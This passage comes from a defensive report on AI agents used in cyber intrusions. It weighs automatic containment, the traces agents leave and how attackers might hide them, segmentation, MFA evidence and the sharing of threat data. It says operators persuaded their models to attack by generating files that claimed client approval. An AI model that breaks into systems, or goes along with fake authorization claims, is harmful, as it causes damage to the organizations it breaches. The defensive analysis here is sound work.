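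The FBI therefore recommends that systems revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. CISA's alert is a little more cautious and recommends naming in advance the people who may carry out approved and tested containment steps. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also presents the alert as a call for speed.

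Automatic responses also make mistakes faster. Suppose a company has 50,000 logins a day and its software wrongly blocks one in 10,000. Five employees a day would be locked out, which is tolerable if the help desk can let them back in within minutes. Automatically disconnecting a factory's control system five times a day would be disastrous. An attacker who knew what triggered the response could also set it off on purpose to shut the company down. Automation is therefore best suited to steps that are easy to undo, such as ending a session or suspending a token.

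Detection can help even when it isn't fast, because some operations are slow. The longest ones in Unit 42's report lasted over 50 hours, so a team that worked only office hours would usually have had a chance to notice them. One failed operation in the Amazon case involved 148 actions in 16 hours, or about one every six and a half minutes. Each action could contain many requests, but an alarm that reacts only to sudden bursts might miss an attack like this.

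### The traces that AI agents leave

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Unit 42 study published on 24 November (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), describes traces that could help defenders recognize an AI agent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that the study covers more than 10 campaigns between July and September in which attackers planted a web shell on a victim's server and then let an AI agent take over.

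The clearest sign of an agent was the pace of the commands. The median gap between them was 23.9 seconds while a person was typing and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. The agents also organized their commands under section headers and added unusually detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why.

Another sign was how the agents reacted to failure. One tried five ways to gain more access rights, one after another. The FBI lists similar behavior, including quickly changing a request that has just failed and using newly found passwords.

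An attacker can easily remove some of these traces, perhaps with a single instruction to leave out comments. Hiding the pace would require slowing the agent down, which would sacrifice most of the advantage of using one. One campaign in the study involved over 8,000 commands, which would take about three hours at 1.4 seconds each and 53 hours at the human pace.

The study doesn't establish how well the traces work as an alarm. Unit 42 reported headers in every campaign, but that result is partly circular if its researchers used headers to identify AI campaigns. False alarms are also likely, because a company's own programmers may use AI agents that write the same headers and comments. A company could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when the traces appear on a machine where nobody should be programming, such as a public web server.

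Many of these traces appear only after an intruder can run commands on the victim's machine. At the teachers' union and the defense-policy program, the agents may have only sent requests to a website. Defenders there would have had to look for other signs in the website's logs, such as a new account reading thousands of records in order.

The FBI warns that attackers may label their traffic with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan". The Cairn operators used a similar claim to persuade their models. According to Zorz, each operation generated a file declaring that a client had approved the work. An organization that sees traffic labeled as a security test should check with whoever orders its tests, and treat the traffic as an attack if nobody ordered one.

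### Flaws that have no patch

Patching couldn't have stopped the zero-day in Amazon's case, but other familiar measures could have limited the attack.

MONAI Label is a research tool, so the public has little reason to use it. A VPN would have kept the agents from reaching it until they found another way in. If the program had run under an account that could write only to the folder it needed, the operating system would have stopped the agents from saving files anywhere else.

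Segmentation means dividing a network so that a break-in on one part doesn't give attackers access to the rest. A hospital might keep its visitors' Wi-Fi separate from its patient records. If a university had separated its research tools this way, a breach of one server might not have reached its payroll system.

There is some direct evidence that later defenses work against agents. The FBI's alert lists four techniques that ARTEX agents used to try to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. Security software on the machines blocked those attempts. But the alert also lists the theft of a domain's master key, so such defenses didn't work everywhere. It also describes agents looking for machines without the security software, which suggests that protecting most machines isn't enough.

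These measures help least when the exposed program itself holds the valuable data. The union's website presumably needed access to the member database, so separating the two networks completely would have broken the site. Limiting how much data one account could read would have helped more.

Zero-days also seem to be a small part of the problem so far. Unit 42 found that the attack in the ransom case did not require a new one, and the agents in its November study relied on familiar tools. An organization with default passwords on public systems should probably change them before worrying about unknown flaws.

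### Which recommendations have measurements behind them

The evidence is strongest for MFA. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity and estimated that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the result because it sells login services, and the study predates the current agents. Still, an agent that guesses a password needs a second factor just as a human attacker does. The estimate may not fully apply to agents, because they can easily search for a login page where the company forgot to require MFA.

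The evidence for basic measures as a package is weaker. The British government reports that organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme, make 92 percent fewer cyber-insurance claims. The scheme includes updates, access control and secure settings, so it overlaps heavily with Unit 42's advice. But organizations that seek a certificate are probably more careful in other ways, so the difference can't all be attributed to the controls.

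Other controls hardly need a statistical study. If a storage location blocks uploads from strangers, they can't overwrite a ballot document through it. But an organization may not find every location that needs this restriction, and a large organization may have thousands.

The case for automatic containment, segmentation and searching for agents' traces is based mainly on expert judgment, at least for AI-run attacks. CISA's alert contains no figures on how well its recommendations work. CISA and the companies have seen many intrusions, so their judgment is well informed, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of similar organizations with and without these measures.

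Unit 42 may have the data for a small comparison between the targets that were breached and those that were not. The attackers breached 10 of the 19 known targets and apparently failed to breach the other nine. If those nine mostly had MFA and few exposed systems while the 10 did not, that would be direct, though limited, evidence for Unit 42's advice. The comparison would need to account for the operators' effort, since they may have spent less time on some targets than on others.

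### Shared warnings and the tracking of servers

A single organization sees only the attacks on itself, so some defenses work better when organizations share what they know. The FBI's ARTEX alert of 13 November is one attempt to share such knowledge. Much of its information about ARTEX also applies to Cairn, because the flaws it lists include insecure direct object references, authentication bypasses, weak administrator passwords and stolen VPN details. The FBI also warns that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. The defense-policy program's open registration endpoint sounds like one of these.

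According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), most of the case detail in the FBI alert comes from companies, so the alert adds less independent evidence than a reader might expect. There are also two versions of one important sentence. In one, an attack on a backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. In the other, published in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attack led only to "attempted sign-ins". YAC News, citing Microsoft's account, also describes attempted sign-ins, so the milder wording is probably right.

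On 5 December the FBI followed up with a list of internet addresses that attackers had used. It advised organizations to check the addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies may have reassigned them to innocent customers. The FBI had also launched a 90-day campaign called Countershift, which Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, described as a response to the speed of these intrusions. One of the campaign's aims is to get reports of possible intrusions to the right people sooner, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.

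JPCERT/CC is looking for the attackers' servers. Working with foreign security companies, it found about 1,000 suspected bases for AI-run attacks that had been online since October, and it is tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most hosted tools such as ARTEX. On 23 October, JPCERT/CC added attempted attacks with Cairn and similar tools to an existing alert (春夏冬, *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起*, 2026).

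When the servers reveal likely targets, JPCERT/CC contacts those organizations. Amazon similarly worked with a government partner to notify the victims in the university case. Such a warning can arrive in time during a 50-hour operation, but is very unlikely to during a 20-minute one. A late warning can still prompt a cleanup, which matters when an intruder has left working accounts and tokens behind.

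Tracking is limited because an attacker can rent a new server within minutes, and one who secures the control panel is harder to find. The 1,000 servers are only suspected bases, and some could belong to legitimate testers. But tracking costs potential victims nothing, and it can help small organizations that will never have their own security team.
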